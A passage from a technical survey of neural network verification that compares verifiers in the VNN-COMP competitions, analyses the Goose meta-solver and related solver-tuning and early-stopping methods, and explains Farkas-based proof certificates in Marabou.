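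| Any CPU verifier | 1,913 | | | 972 | | |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |
| α,β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| Any GPU verifier | 2,308 | | | 2,364 | | |

The study concludes that the leading verifiers complement each other, and the table supports this. No verifier leads its group, CPU or GPU, on both types of image, and every leader misses queries that another tool solves. α,β-CROWN solved the most digit queries, but its marginal contribution there is zero because BaDNB or MN-BaB also solved each of them.

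The ranking also depends on the size of the allowed change. Across nine sizes from 0.004 to 0.04, Marabou solved 784 digit queries that no other CPU verifier solved. Most of these were at the larger sizes, and only 20 were at 0.012.

Some of the differences have little to do with search. On the photographs, each CPU verifier stopped with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 queries, usually because it could not process the network. Neurify failed on many digit networks because it didn't support their input shape. nnenum failed on digits because it ran out of memory, and with ten times as much memory it mostly ran out of time instead.

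The researchers also reanalysed the 2022 competition. On fully connected networks, nnenum solved 411 queries and PeregriNN, another CPU verifier, solved 397. According to the study, each solved many queries that the other missed, but "many" seems too strong. The Shapley values of the seven CPU tools add up to about 434, which is the number of queries that at least one of them solved, so PeregriNN can have solved at most about 23 that nnenum missed. α,β-CROWN solved 448, more than all seven together.

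The same competition's results on convolutional and residual networks are better evidence. α,β-CROWN solved 312 of the queries on these networks and Marabou solved only 122, but Marabou was the only tool that solved 36 of those 122.

### When a portfolio would help

Combining verifiers with different strengths in a portfolio helps only if there are queries that the best single verifier fails to solve or solves slowly, and a way to recognise them with little computation. In König's main experiment, picking the best CPU verifier for each query would have solved about 6% more queries than using the single best one throughout, for both digits and photographs. Among the GPU verifiers, the gain would have been 2.7% for digits and 1.4% for photographs.

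Running two verifiers side by side avoids having to choose between them, but part of the computing time then goes to the less suitable one. When two verifiers ran for half an hour each instead of one running for an hour, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 digit queries, only 18 more than VeriNet alone. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 photograph queries, 48 more than Neurify alone and nearly all of the 972 that any CPU verifier could solve.

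A portfolio can also save time on queries that the best verifier would have solved anyway, if choosing a verifier takes less time than it saves. Suppose the best verifier solves every query in 10 seconds, and another solves a fifth of them in 2 seconds and fails on the rest. Perfect choices would save 1.6 seconds per query on average, so a selection step that takes 2 seconds would make the portfolio slower than the best verifier alone.

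A meta-solver can read the layer types and input shape from the network file and rule out tools that don't support them in almost no time. Choosing between two tools that both accept the network and differ only in how well their search performs on it is harder.

By 2026 there was less to gain from choosing among tools, at least in the competition. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track, so a perfect choice among all the tools could have added at most 209. Of these, 77 concern vision transformers, a type of image classifier. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries in that set, while α,β-CROWN solved 123. But the set's designers had removed most queries with counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound tools, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. An unsound verifier can appear to complement the others by claiming to solve queries that they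 don't. On the other benchmarks, only Vibecheck solved more queries than α,β-CROWN, with 178 to 177 on Tiny ImageNet, although tools with similar totals may have solved different queries.

These results also depend on tuning. α,β-CROWN did much worse with default settings in the NeuralSAT comparison, so someone who runs it untuned has more to gain from adding a second verifier.

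## Goose: a meta-solver that predicts which verifier to run

Users rarely know in advance which verifier will be fastest on a given network. Goose, which Scott and colleagues presented in 2022, is a meta-solver, meaning that it answers a query by running other solvers. It uses a trained model to predict how long each of 14 procedures would take, then gives most of the running time to the most promising ones.

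### MachSMT, the forerunner

The idea of choosing an algorithm separately for each problem goes back to a 1976 paper by John Rice. SATzilla later made it popular for SAT solvers, using models that predict running times from features of the formula. Goose's direct forerunner, *MachSMT* by Scott, Niemetz and colleagues, chooses among SMT solvers using two kinds of model. One predicts a solver's running time, and the other predicts which of two solvers will be faster.

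*Meta-Solving via Machine Learning for Automated Reasoning* (Scott, 2024) reports that predicting running times worked better. Most of its results use PAR-2, which counts the running time of each solved query and twice the time limit for each unsolved one, so lower is better. MachSMT improved on the best single solver in 57 of 119 divisions of the 2019 and 2020 SMT competitions. In the other 62, the best single solver would have done at least as well, though a user would have had to know which one to choose.

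A second test used 23 configurations of the SMT solver cvc5. For competitions, cvc5's developers run these one after another, setting the order and time limits by hand. MachSMT used its predictions to set the order and time limits instead, and solved 898 more problems, which improved the total PAR-2 by 5%. It predicted exact running times quite poorly, but selecting a solver mostly requires ranking the solvers correctly, which it often did.

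The choice of features also mattered. On queries about firewalls and routers, MachSMT improved on the best single solver's PAR-2 score by 42.5% with general features. Adding a few more, such as the number of firewall rules, raised the improvement to 77.3%.

### Subqueries and features

Goose first splits the property into subqueries in DNNV's canonical form, any of which may have a solution and so give a counterexample. It then describes each subquery by about 500 numbers, or features. The 2022 paper doesn't list them, but Scott's thesis lists a later set, which includes:

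- the size of the network file, the shape of the input and output, and how many operations of each type the network contains
- the smallest, largest and average weights for each type of operation, with percentiles in steps of 5%
- how many inequalities, "ands", "ors" and "nots" the property contains
- the fraction of neurons that are unstable.

Scott acknowledges that such features lose a lot of information. For example, shuffling the weights within a layer would leave all the weight statistics unchanged but produce a different network.

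Some features identify the procedure whose running time the model should predict, so one model can handle all 14 procedures and the developers don't have to run every procedure on every training query.

### Predicting running time and satisfiability

The model is itself a ReLU network, with eight layers of 1,024 neurons. For each pair of subquery and procedure, it predicts the logarithm of the PAR-2 score and whether the answer will be "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". Because the procedure is part of the input, the satisfiability prediction can vary between procedures, although it should not. Goose therefore averages over the procedures to get one probability of satisfiability for each subquery.

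Goose then starts with the subquery most likely to be satisfiable. Suppose a query has nine subqueries that take 10 seconds each, and exactly one has a solution. Goose finishes in 10 seconds if it tries that one first and in 90 if it tries it last, while a random order takes 50 seconds on average. If no subquery has a solution, the order makes no difference because Goose has to refute all nine. Good predictions of satisfiability therefore let Goose find counterexamples sooner but don't speed up proofs.

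### The 14 procedures

| Type | Procedures | Number | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised verifiers | Marabou (for its Reluplex procedure), nnenum | 2 | proof or counterexample |
| Translation to a MILP solver | SCIP, Gurobi | 2 | proof or counterexample |
| Translation to an SMT solver | cvc5, Z3 | 2 | proof or counterexample |
| Gradient attack (PGD) | two configurations | 2 | counterexample |
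| Random fuzzing, which tries random allowed inputs | two configurations | 2 | counterexample |
| Approximate bounding with auto_LiRPA, then a MILP solver | two variants each for SCIP and Gurobi | 4 | proof |

auto_LiRPA is the bound-propagation library inside α,β-CROWN. Goose uses this library but doesn't include α,β-CROWN itself.

A complete procedure can stay complete when its bounds come from an over-approximation, although Scott and colleagues say it becomes incomplete. The big-M encoding of a ReLU, for example, is exact with any valid bounds. The procedure does become incomplete if the translator replaces a function with linear limits above and below, as it might for a smooth activation function.

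### Dividing the time

For each subquery, Goose runs the procedures one after another, starting with the one it expects to be fastest. It divides the time with a formula called softmin. If the predicted values are x₁, x₂ and so on, procedure i receives the share

exp(−xᵢ) / (exp(−x₁) + exp(−x₂) + …)

Take three procedures with predicted values 1, 2 and 4, and a 60-second round with only one subquery:

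| Predicted value | exp(−x) | Share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.71 | 42 s |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.26 | 16 s |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 2 s |

With nine subqueries, Goose would first divide the 60 seconds by nine, and the favourite would get less than 5 seconds on each.

The 2022 paper describes the predicted values as running times, but the model is trained on logarithms of PAR-2, and the thesis applies the formula to those. If the logarithms are natural, the values 1, 2 and 4 stand for 2.7, 7.4 and 55 seconds, and each procedure's share is inversely proportional to its predicted time, because exp(−log T) = 1/T. A procedure predicted to take 10 seconds then gets twice the share of one predicted to take 20. If the formula were applied to plain seconds, it would get about 22,000 times the share.

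In the example, the procedure predicted to need 55 seconds gets only 2, so running it helps only if the prediction is wrong. The developers stopped each training run after 30 seconds and counted every failure as 60, so a prediction of 55 seconds means that the procedure will probably fail. The model therefore could not learn to distinguish a procedure that needs 40 seconds from one that needs an hour. Most time limits in the test were between two and twelve minutes, long enough for this difference to matter.

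### Longer and longer rounds

If a round ends without an answer, Goose starts another with a longer time limit and skips the subqueries it has already refuted. Scott and colleagues call this time-iterative deepening, after a similar technique in game-playing programs. It relies on most running times being either very short or very long, so that briefly trying every procedure often settles the query and wastes little time if it doesn't.

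The time limits grow exponentially from round to round, starting at 30 seconds in the version described in the thesis. If they doubled each time, the first four would be 30, 60, 120 and 240 seconds. A query that reached the fourth round would have used 210 seconds, which is less than that round's own limit. If the fourth round succeeded quickly, though, the failed rounds would account for most of the total time. Competition limits also leave room for only a few rounds. With the same doubling and the 116 seconds allowed for each ACAS Xu query in 2021, Goose would complete two rounds and be 26 seconds into a third when time ran out.

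### Two meanings of "unsatisfiable"

The 2022 paper uses "unsatisfiable" in two inconsistent ways. In the prose, the specification ψ is the desired property, and Goose returns "unsatisfiable" exactly when every allowed input satisfies it. But the algorithm splits ψ itself into subqueries and returns "unsatisfiable" when none of them has a solution. If ψ were the desired property, this result would mean that no allowed input satisfies it.

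The consistent reading is that the subqueries describe forbidden outputs, so Goose has to negate the property before splitting it. "Unsatisfiable" then means the property is proved, as in VNN-COMP. Scott's thesis restates the theorem behind the canonical form this way, saying that a network has the property exactly when none of the subqueries has a solution.

According to the thesis, Goose checks each counterexample by running the network on it. It accepts an answer of "unsatisfiable" without a similar check, so a single unsound procedure can make Goose report a false proof.

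### The test on the 2021 competition

To train the model, Scott and colleagues generated 10,000 random queries with a fuzzer. They then tested Goose on more than 800 queries from VNN-COMP 2021 and compared it with the twelve tools that had entered. The totals for Goose and the best six were:

| Tool | Total PAR-2 (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Goose | 42,917 |
| α,β-CROWN | 81,456 |
| VeriNet | 96,584 |
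| ERAN | 143,569 |
| OVAL | 148,884 |
| Marabou | 285,863 |
| nnenum | 333,131 |

Goose's total was 47.3% lower than that of α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, and far lower than those of Marabou and nnenum, two of the procedures Goose can call.

The incomplete procedures were especially effective in the first round, and PGD did extremely well on satisfiable queries. Among the complete procedures, Goose strongly favored Gurobi. SCIP was generally slower than Gurobi but up to seven times as fast on several queries, so the two MILP solvers partly complement each other.

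Scott and colleagues argue that the model didn't overfit, because its training queries came from a different source than the test queries. This is a good precaution, and few studies of learned selectors go as far. MachSMT's competition results, for example, came from cross-validation, which trains and tests on different parts of the same collection.

However, PAR-2 mixes speed with the number of queries solved. Suppose two tools each try 100 queries with a limit of 300 seconds. One solves 90 in 1 second each and scores 90 + 10 × 600 = 6,090. The other solves 92 in 15 seconds each and scores 1,380 + 8 × 600 = 6,180, which is worse although it solved more. Goose's lead of 38,538 seconds over α,β-CROWN could come from almost instantly solving 64 queries on which α,β-CROWN timed out after five minutes, or from saving about 45 seconds on every query. The paper plots how many queries each tool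 solved but gives no counts.

The competition scored tools differently, giving ten points for a proof or a difficult counterexample but only one for a counterexample that random tests or a simple attack could find (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*). PAR-2 gives full credit for these easy counterexamples, which favors Goose because its attacks found so many of them. The competition also deducted 100 points for an incorrect answer, while PAR-2 has no such penalty. Scott and colleagues report that the competition's ranking correlates strongly with theirs, but they did not calculate an official score for Goose.

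The weakest totals are weak mostly because those verifiers did not enter every benchmark. RPM, for example, entered only ACAS Xu, and its total of 435,868 seems to count all queries from the other benchmarks as failures.

### The adaptive version

The 2022 paper doesn't test Goose's three techniques separately, so it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing procedures, ordering the subqueries or repeating with longer limits. Scott's thesis does test them separately, using a later version of Goose that also learns more from its own failures.

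The later version has features that record whether Marabou, Gurobi or PGD has failed on a subquery after half a second, 2 seconds, 10 seconds and so on. The model might predict that a subquery is satisfiable and allocate most of the first round to PGD. If PGD fails, these features change and the model makes new predictions, which may favour a complete verifier in the next round. MachSMT, by contrast, doesn't revise its initial choice.

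This version also divides time unequally among the subqueries. It applies softmax, which works like softmin but favours large values, to their probabilities of being satisfiable. Two subqueries with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would receive 69% and 31% of the time. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, no subquery can receive more than about 2.7 times as much time as another. This limit is sensible because a proof must also refute the subqueries that seem unlikely to be satisfiable.

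The model itself is much smaller, with 128 neurons per layer and, according to Scott, 196 features. It was trained in the same way, on 10,000 fuzzer-made queries with a 30-second limit. Scott tested it on the 2021 queries and on more than 1,500 from 2022, and also switched off some of the techniques:

| Version or tool | PAR-2, 2021 queries | PAR-2, 2022 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full Goose | 50,765 | 122,883 |
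| Without satisfiability prediction | 50,807 | 138,060 |
| Choice of procedure only | 67,260 | 147,065 |
| Longer rounds only | 109,041 | 176,079 |
| α,β-CROWN | 81,456 | 162,076 |
| Fastest competition tool for each query | 52,044 | 69,764 |

Choosing the procedure is the most useful of the three techniques. It beats α,β-CROWN on both sets when used alone. Longer rounds alone do worse than α,β-CROWN on both, but adding them to procedure choice reduces the total by a further 24% on the 2021 queries and 6% on the 2022 queries.

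Satisfiability prediction made almost no difference in 2021 and reduced the total by 11% in 2022. Scott explains that all but two of the benchmarks consisted of local robustness queries, which Goose does not split because they are already in canonical form. That is true of a query about one wrong label, but a query about all nine wrong labels for a digit splits into nine subqueries. Whatever the reason, Goose rarely had several subqueries to order, so this technique remains largely untested.

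The table also lacks a simple hand-written schedule as a baseline, such as running PGD for a fixed time and then Gurobi. The results show that Goose does better with the learned choice than without it, but not that it beats such a schedule.

Full Goose, the adaptive version, reduced α,β-CROWN's total by 37.7% on the 2021 queries, less than the 47.3% that the original version achieved on the same competition in the 2022 paper. The smaller model may be one reason. On the 2022 queries, the thesis reports a 25.6% reduction, but its totals give 24.2%.

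The last row of the table is the total for a perfect selector, which would run only the fastest competition tool on each query and spend no time choosing. On the 2021 queries, its total would have been 36% lower than α,β-CROWN's. In König's study, perfect choices would have solved only 1 to 6% more queries than the best single verifier, but that measure leaves out time saved on queries the best verifier would have solved anyway, which PAR-2 includes.

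Goose did slightly better than this perfect selector in 2021, which is possible because Goose has its own procedures and doesn't choose among the competition tools. It must have solved some queries that none of them solved, or solved some faster than any of them did. In 2022, Goose beat every individual tool but fell far short of the perfect selector. A selector with access to the competition tools might therefore have done much better, if it could predict their running times well enough.

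### Newer rivals, and no competition entry

Goose's results compare it with the 2021 and 2022 versions of α,β-CROWN, which has improved every year since. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes an extension of its branch and bound from ReLU to general non-linear functions. The 2024 version added the learned inequalities of BICCOS and made better use of time and GPUs, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). Clip-and-Verify followed in 2025, and the developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it cut running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

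None of these reports lists Goose as an entrant, and neither do those for 2021, 2022 and 2026, so nobody has tested it under competition rules, with the organisers running the tool and deducting points for wrong answers. Two of its developers, Guanting Pan and Vijay Ganesh, entered a different tool, CGDTest, in 2022 (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). CGDTest searches for counterexamples by gradient descent and cannot prove properties. It came fifth of eleven. The Goose Project website still describes Goose as "upcoming" and has an unfilled placeholder where the size of the improvement should be.

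Some competition tools already switch between methods, but their developers make the choice by hand. MN-BaB, which came second in 2022, can split neurons, split the input ranges or pass the whole query to a MILP solver, and its developers picked a mode for each benchmark or type of network. Goose chooses automatically for each subquery, but it may choose badly when a query differs a lot from its training data. Scott lists this among its limitations. Another is that Goose, like other neural network verifiers, cannot handle networks as large as modern language models.

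## Tuning solvers, building portfolios and giving up early

Goose selects which procedure to run on a query, but its developers fixed each procedure's settings in advance. Settings can matter as much as the choice of solver. Gurobi, for example, has dozens of parameters that affect its speed, such as the rule for picking the next variable in a simplex step. Another decision is when to abandon a run, since a query that times out uses the whole time limit and gives no answer. Researchers have automated both tuning and early stopping, mostly without combining them with the choice of solver.

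### Several settings for one MILP solver

An automatic tuner picks settings, runs the solver on a sample query with a time limit, records how long it took, and uses the results to pick the next settings. SMAC, a widely used tuner, fits a statistical model to the recorded times and uses it to choose promising settings to try. When its own time budget runs out, SMAC returns the best settings it has found.

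König devotes a thesis chapter to tuning Gurobi for two verifiers that depend on it, MIPVerify and Venus. Their developers had worked on shrinking the encoding and pruning the search, but had left Gurobi at its default settings. König used SMAC to adjust 62 Gurobi parameters. No single configuration improved the average time much, because the queries were too different. One configuration could be 500 times as fast as the default on one query but time out on another that the default could solve.

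König therefore used Hydra, which builds a portfolio of configurations that make up for each other's failures. Hydra calls SMAC repeatedly but changes how it scores a candidate. Suppose the time limit is 100 seconds, a timeout counts as 1,000, and the portfolio so far contains only the default:

| Query | Default | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 4 s | timeout |
| 2 | 5 s | 4 s | timeout |
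| 3 | timeout | timeout | 2 s |
| Total on its own | 1,010 | 1,008 | 2,002 |
| Total together with the default | | 1,008 | 12 |

Ordinary tuning would choose A, which is slightly better than the default. Hydra scores a candidate using the faster of the candidate and the existing portfolio on each query, so B's failures on the first two queries don't hurt its score, and it easily beats A. In the next round, Hydra looks for a configuration that helps where both the default and B are slow.

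König ran four rounds, each with two 24-hour runs of SMAC, or 192 hours of tuning for each portfolio. He then discarded any configuration that had not helped on a separate set of queries. The finished portfolio runs its configurations in parallel, one per processor core, and stops as soon as one finds an answer. To keep the comparison fair, König measured CPU time, so four cores running for ten seconds count as 40 seconds.

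The tests used the ACAS Xu networks and two digit classifiers. One classifier had been trained for robustness and was unusually hard to verify. The other, mnistnet, came from Venus's developers. König used 184 of the 10,000 queries for each classifier for tuning and validation.

| Verifier | Network | Mean CPU time, default | Mean CPU time, portfolio | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
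| MIPVerify | robust classifier | 20,117 s | 8,478 s | 17.66% | 14.96% |
| MIPVerify | mnistnet | 2,969 s | 1,844 s | 1.57% | 1.38% |
| Venus | robust classifier | 6,534 s | 636 s | 9.76% | 6.10% |
| Venus | mnistnet | 1,975 s | 272 s | 1.63% | 0.58% |
| Venus | ACAS Xu | 1,314 s | 443 s | one query more than the portfolio | |

The improvements range from a factor of 1.6 to 10.3. For the first row, König's headline factor of 4.7 compares the portfolio with Gurobi running on 32 cores, as MIPVerify's developers had used it. Gurobi used its CPU time better on a single core, and the factor is 2.4 against that setup.

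These means count each timeout as ten times the limit and leave out queries that no version solved. Much of the improvement therefore comes from fewer timeouts, and typical queries sped up by less than the factors suggest. In the third row, a timeout counts as 144,000 seconds. The default timed out on 379 queries that the portfolio solved, which accounts for about 5,800 seconds of the default's 6,534-second mean. On ACAS Xu, a single such query accounts for nearly the whole difference. With MIPVerify on the robust classifier, the portfolio solved 378 queries that the single-core default did not, but failed on 108 that the default solved.

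Part of the gain on Venus may come from switching off Venus's own inequalities rather than from tuning Gurobi. Venus normally adds these inequalities to tighten the relaxation, but some of Gurobi's parameters have to stay untouched when it does. König switched the inequalities off so that SMAC could tune all of Gurobi's parameters.

Tuning also needs queries that the solver can finish. MIPVerify timed out on more than 80% of the ACAS Xu queries, and so did every configuration that SMAC tried on them. SMAC had nothing to learn from, so König left this combination out.

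A trained selector could save up to three-quarters of the computing time by running just one of the four configurations, but it would need a lot of training data and would sometimes choose badly. In master's theses at Leiden University, Kareem (2023) studied selection for the same class of verifier in *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, and Spek (2023) developed a framework for portfolios of different verifiers in *Auto-Verify*.

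### Tuning the verifier itself

A verifier has settings, such as how long to search for a counterexample and which ReLU to split first. α,β-CROWN depends heavily on the settings its developers choose by hand for each competition benchmark. Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos addressed this in a conference paper, *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN*, cited in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). Kaulen also wrote SuperSimple, partly because leading verifiers are so complex to configure, according to the tool's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

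Automatic tuning can also improve the relaxation directly. For smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, a verifier can choose among many pairs of lines that bound the curve from above and below. A parameter search over these lines improved the average lower bound on the output by 25% on several robustness benchmarks.

In the newest work on SMT solvers, *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), AI agents propose settings for cvc5, one of the solvers Goose can call. The agents read cvc5's source code and documentation, the result for each problem, and the proposals that earlier sessions rejected. A test program then evaluates their suggestions. The resulting settings depend on the type of problem, and cvc5's code stays unchanged.

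### Tuning on pieces of the same query

Hydra needs a collection of similar queries and days of computing. This is no help to someone with a single hard query. Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2026), in *Cubing for Tuning*, instead split the query into many cases and use some of them to tune the solver for the rest. Their method, TACO, has four steps:

1. Try cases under a small budget, each with randomly chosen settings. Set aside those of medium difficulty for tuning. Split any case that exceeds the budget into smaller ones.
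2. Search for settings that reduce the total work on the cases set aside. The search first changes one setting at a time, then makes random changes and occasionally accepts a worse result, much as DeepSoI does with phases.
3. Compare the new settings with the default on a fresh set of cases. If the new settings lose, use them only for a short first attempt at each remaining case, followed by the default.
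4. Solve the remaining cases.

The first step keeps only cases of medium difficulty, because very easy ones take about the same time with any settings and very hard ones take too long to solve repeatedly. This step can also answer the whole query if it finds a solution in one of the cases or rules all of them out.

TACO measures work by counting dead ends or guesses, since running times vary from run to run. But a lower count doesn't always mean a shorter running time. For example, a SAT solver that never deletes a learned clause reaches fewer dead ends but may run more slowly because it has more clauses to check. Wu and colleagues therefore had to choose settings for which the count and the running time change together.

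On 24 hard SAT problems, TACO reduced the number of dead ends on all of them and the running time on all but one. For one problem about multiplier circuits, it found settings that made the solver Kissat pick variables in a fixed order, which cut the running time by more than 40%. Kissat normally adapts this order during the search, so few users would have thought to try a fixed one.

For neural networks, Wu and colleagues used Marabou with 12 possible combinations of settings. The settings determined how often to split on a neuron instead of an input range, and how to choose the neuron. Each query had eight cores and a one-hour time limit.

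| Queries | Splitting without tuning | TACO | Marabou's own parallel mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 on activation patterns | 163 solved | 216 solved | 216 solved |
| 259 on robot loops | 259 solved in 93,764 s | 259 solved in 66,532 s | 258 solved in 108,459 s |

The queries in the first set test whether a particular pattern of active neurons guarantees a particular label. TACO solved many more of them than plain splitting because its first step tries many cases briefly, which finds counterexamples sooner. Plain splitting finishes each case before starting the next and can get stuck on a hard one. Tuning didn't contribute, since TACO never found better settings than the default. Goose's short early rounds have the same advantage as TACO's first step. Between them, TACO and parallel Marabou found counterexamples to 230 of the 235 queries, so almost none of these patterns guarantees its label.

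Tuning did help with the robot loops. TACO found new settings for 53 of the 259 queries and cut the total time on those by 44%. All the new settings split input ranges less often, and 45 of them did not split them at all. This is surprising because these networks have at most 20 inputs, and researchers usually recommend splitting inputs when there are few of them. TACO kept the default for the other 206 queries, so even queries from a single application can need different settings, as König had found with Gurobi.

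### Stopping runs that will time out

Someone measuring how often a classifier is provably robust may run a thousand queries, and most of the computing time can go to queries that end without an answer. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, try to recognise these queries early. Every ten seconds, a random forest (200 decision trees whose predictions are averaged) estimates whether the verifier will exceed its 600-second limit. If the forest's confidence in a timeout is above 99%, the method stops the run and returns "unknown". A wrong prediction can therefore lose an answer that the verifier would have found in time, but it cannot produce a false proof.

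The forest uses two groups of features. One describes the query before branching begins:

- the gap between the network's two highest class scores
- the bounds from the first quick analysis
- how close the opening attack came to a counterexample
- the number of unstable neurons

The other group of features tracks the search, including the number of open and closed branches, the current bound on the output, the depth of the tree and the time taken by the latest batch of GPU work. These were the most useful overall. The early bounds and the attack result helped mainly at the first few checkpoints. The number of unstable neurons mattered little, probably because no run came close to exploring the whole tree within the time limit.

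Kaulen and colleagues tested the method with three verifiers on up to 11 sets of image queries. It cut running time by 64% on average. Among queries still running after ten seconds, it recognised 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of those the verifier would have solved. Adding up their results for α,β-CROWN shows the effect of the confidence threshold:

| Confidence needed to stop a run | Total GPU time | Queries solved |
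|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 326 hours | 5,785 |
| 99% | 71 hours | 17 fewer |
| 90% | 49 hours | 41 fewer |
| 50% | 35 hours | 160 fewer |

Ten of the 17 queries lost at the 99% threshold came from a small convolutional network on which α,β-CROWN had solved 979 of 980 queries. Only one query had timed out, so the forest had almost no examples of timeouts to learn from, and stopping early could save little time. Among the other verifiers, VeriNet had the largest loss on a single benchmark, 8 of the 176 queries it had solved.

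The savings don't include the time needed for training. Fitting a forest takes a fraction of a second, but the training data must come from complete runs of the same verifier on similar queries. In the experiments, each forest learned from four-fifths of a benchmark and predicted the remaining fifth. A user who followed this procedure with only 500 queries would have to run 400 in full to save time on the last 100. The method makes more sense for someone who checks the same network repeatedly.

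A shorter time limit would also have saved much of the time. On the benchmark where early stopping saved the most, only 11 to 15 of the 500 queries were solved after more than ten seconds but within the limit. Stopping every run at ten seconds would have used at most 1.4 GPU hours and lost those 11 to 15 answers. Early stopping with α,β-CROWN used 2.5 hours and lost one answer. The forest is therefore useful mainly because it lets the few slow queries that will succeed keep running.

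Kaulen and colleagues also tried to predict the exact running time after the first ten seconds. They found these predictions too unreliable for practical use, although recognising timeouts worked well. This suggests a modest role for prediction in a meta-solver, which could stop a verifier that is making too little progress and give the remaining time to another. Kaulen and colleagues tested each verifier alone, but they name algorithm selection as a possible next use for their features.

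### Fixed sequences inside a single tool

Most verifiers already combine several methods in an order that their developers chose. They typically begin with an attack, go on to cheap bounds, and start an exact search only if both fail. This captures much of what a selector could offer, because the early steps take so little time. Suppose the attack takes 1 second, the bounds take 2 and the exact search takes 100. If the attack settles 40% of queries, the bounds another 40% and the search the rest, the average time is

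1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22.2 seconds

A perfect selector would go straight to the right method each time and average 21.2 seconds, which saves only one second.

An opening attack often finds a counterexample if one exists. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), α,β-CROWN's opening attack solved every satisfiable query in four sets of image queries, so branch and bound never had to find a counterexample. Predicting satisfiability, as Goose does, would have gained almost nothing there. It might help more where attacks fail, as on SoundnessBench, but those counterexamples are probably also hard to predict.

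There is more to gain from choosing well among exact methods, and developers usually choose by simple rules. Bak and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN was already using Gurobi in 2021 on networks where Gurobi ran fairly fast. In the early-stopping experiments, α,β-CROWN spent the first 40% of its time limit on Gurobi for two fully connected digit networks. PyRAT splits input ranges on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. NNV's developers choose its first analysis for each benchmark based on the size of the network and its input.

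Such rules work when the best method depends on something obvious, like size. They can't handle cases like the robot loops, where the best settings varied between queries of the same kind. A fixed rule can miss savings like the 44% found there on about a fifth of the queries.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck, a new entrant in 2026, combines even more methods. It includes bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, a MILP solver, α-CROWN-style adjustment of the lines below each ReLU, and a GPU-based branch and bound that its developers think may be new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who also work on nnenum, built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that the AI wrote the code from instructions in ordinary language. Vibecheck came second in the competition, and nnenum came eleventh.

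Goose obtains such a mixture by calling separate programs, each of which must load the network and compute its own bounds. When all the methods are in one program, a later step can reuse the bounds from an earlier one. The effort of reimplementing half a dozen published techniques used to be a good reason to call existing tools instead, but that reason is much weaker if a small team with a coding agent can do the work in two months.

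### Selection in software verification

Meta-solving is much more common among tools that verify ordinary software than among those that verify neural networks. About a third of the entries in the 2025 software verification competition, SV-COMP, used algorithm selection or a portfolio. None of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 neural network verification competition mentions a trained model for choosing among verifiers.

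The difference probably comes from the problems themselves. Programs may contain loops, recursion, pointers or several threads. Each of these can rule out some methods and favour others, and a tool can detect them by reading the code. Most neural network queries have a box of inputs, a stack of similar layers and a few output inequalities, so a tool has less to distinguish them by before the search begins. The success of early stopping fits this explanation, since its most useful features became available only once the verifier was running.

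## How far a verifier's answer can be trusted

Verifiers are large programs that perform millions of rounded calculations, and both bugs and rounding have produced wrong answers. A user can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" normally comes with no evidence, so the user has to trust the verifier. Some verifiers therefore also produce a certificate, a proof that a separate and much simpler program can check.

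### A certificate for the two-neuron network

Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz added certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce them. A certificate copies the search tree. Each branching point records a split on a ReLU, and each leaf contains a proof that its linear constraints have no solution.

For the leaves, Marabou relies on a theorem by the mathematician Gyula Farkas. If a set of linear equations has no solution within the bounds on its variables, then there are numbers by which the equations can be multiplied so that they add up to a single equation that clearly cannot hold within those bounds. The list of these multipliers is the leaf's Farkas vector.

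Take again the network with y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and outputs of 2.5 or more are forbidden. With everything moved to one side, the equations are:

- A: x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
- B: x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0
- C: a₁ + a₂ − y = 0
- D: z₁ − a₁ = 0, if neuron 1 is active
- E: z₂ − a₂ = 0, if neuron 2 is active

The certificate has three leaves:

| Leaf | Equations to add | Sum | Largest possible left side |
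|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 inactive | C | a₁ + a₂ − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | A, C, D | x₁ + x₂ + a₂ − y = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| both active | A, B, C, D, E | 2x₁ − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

In each row, the left side would have to be 0 but cannot exceed −0.5, so the leaf contains no counterexample. The multipliers here are all 0 or 1, but in general they can be any numbers, including negative ones. The checker only has to add up the multiplied equations, insert the bound that makes each term largest, and check that the result is negative.

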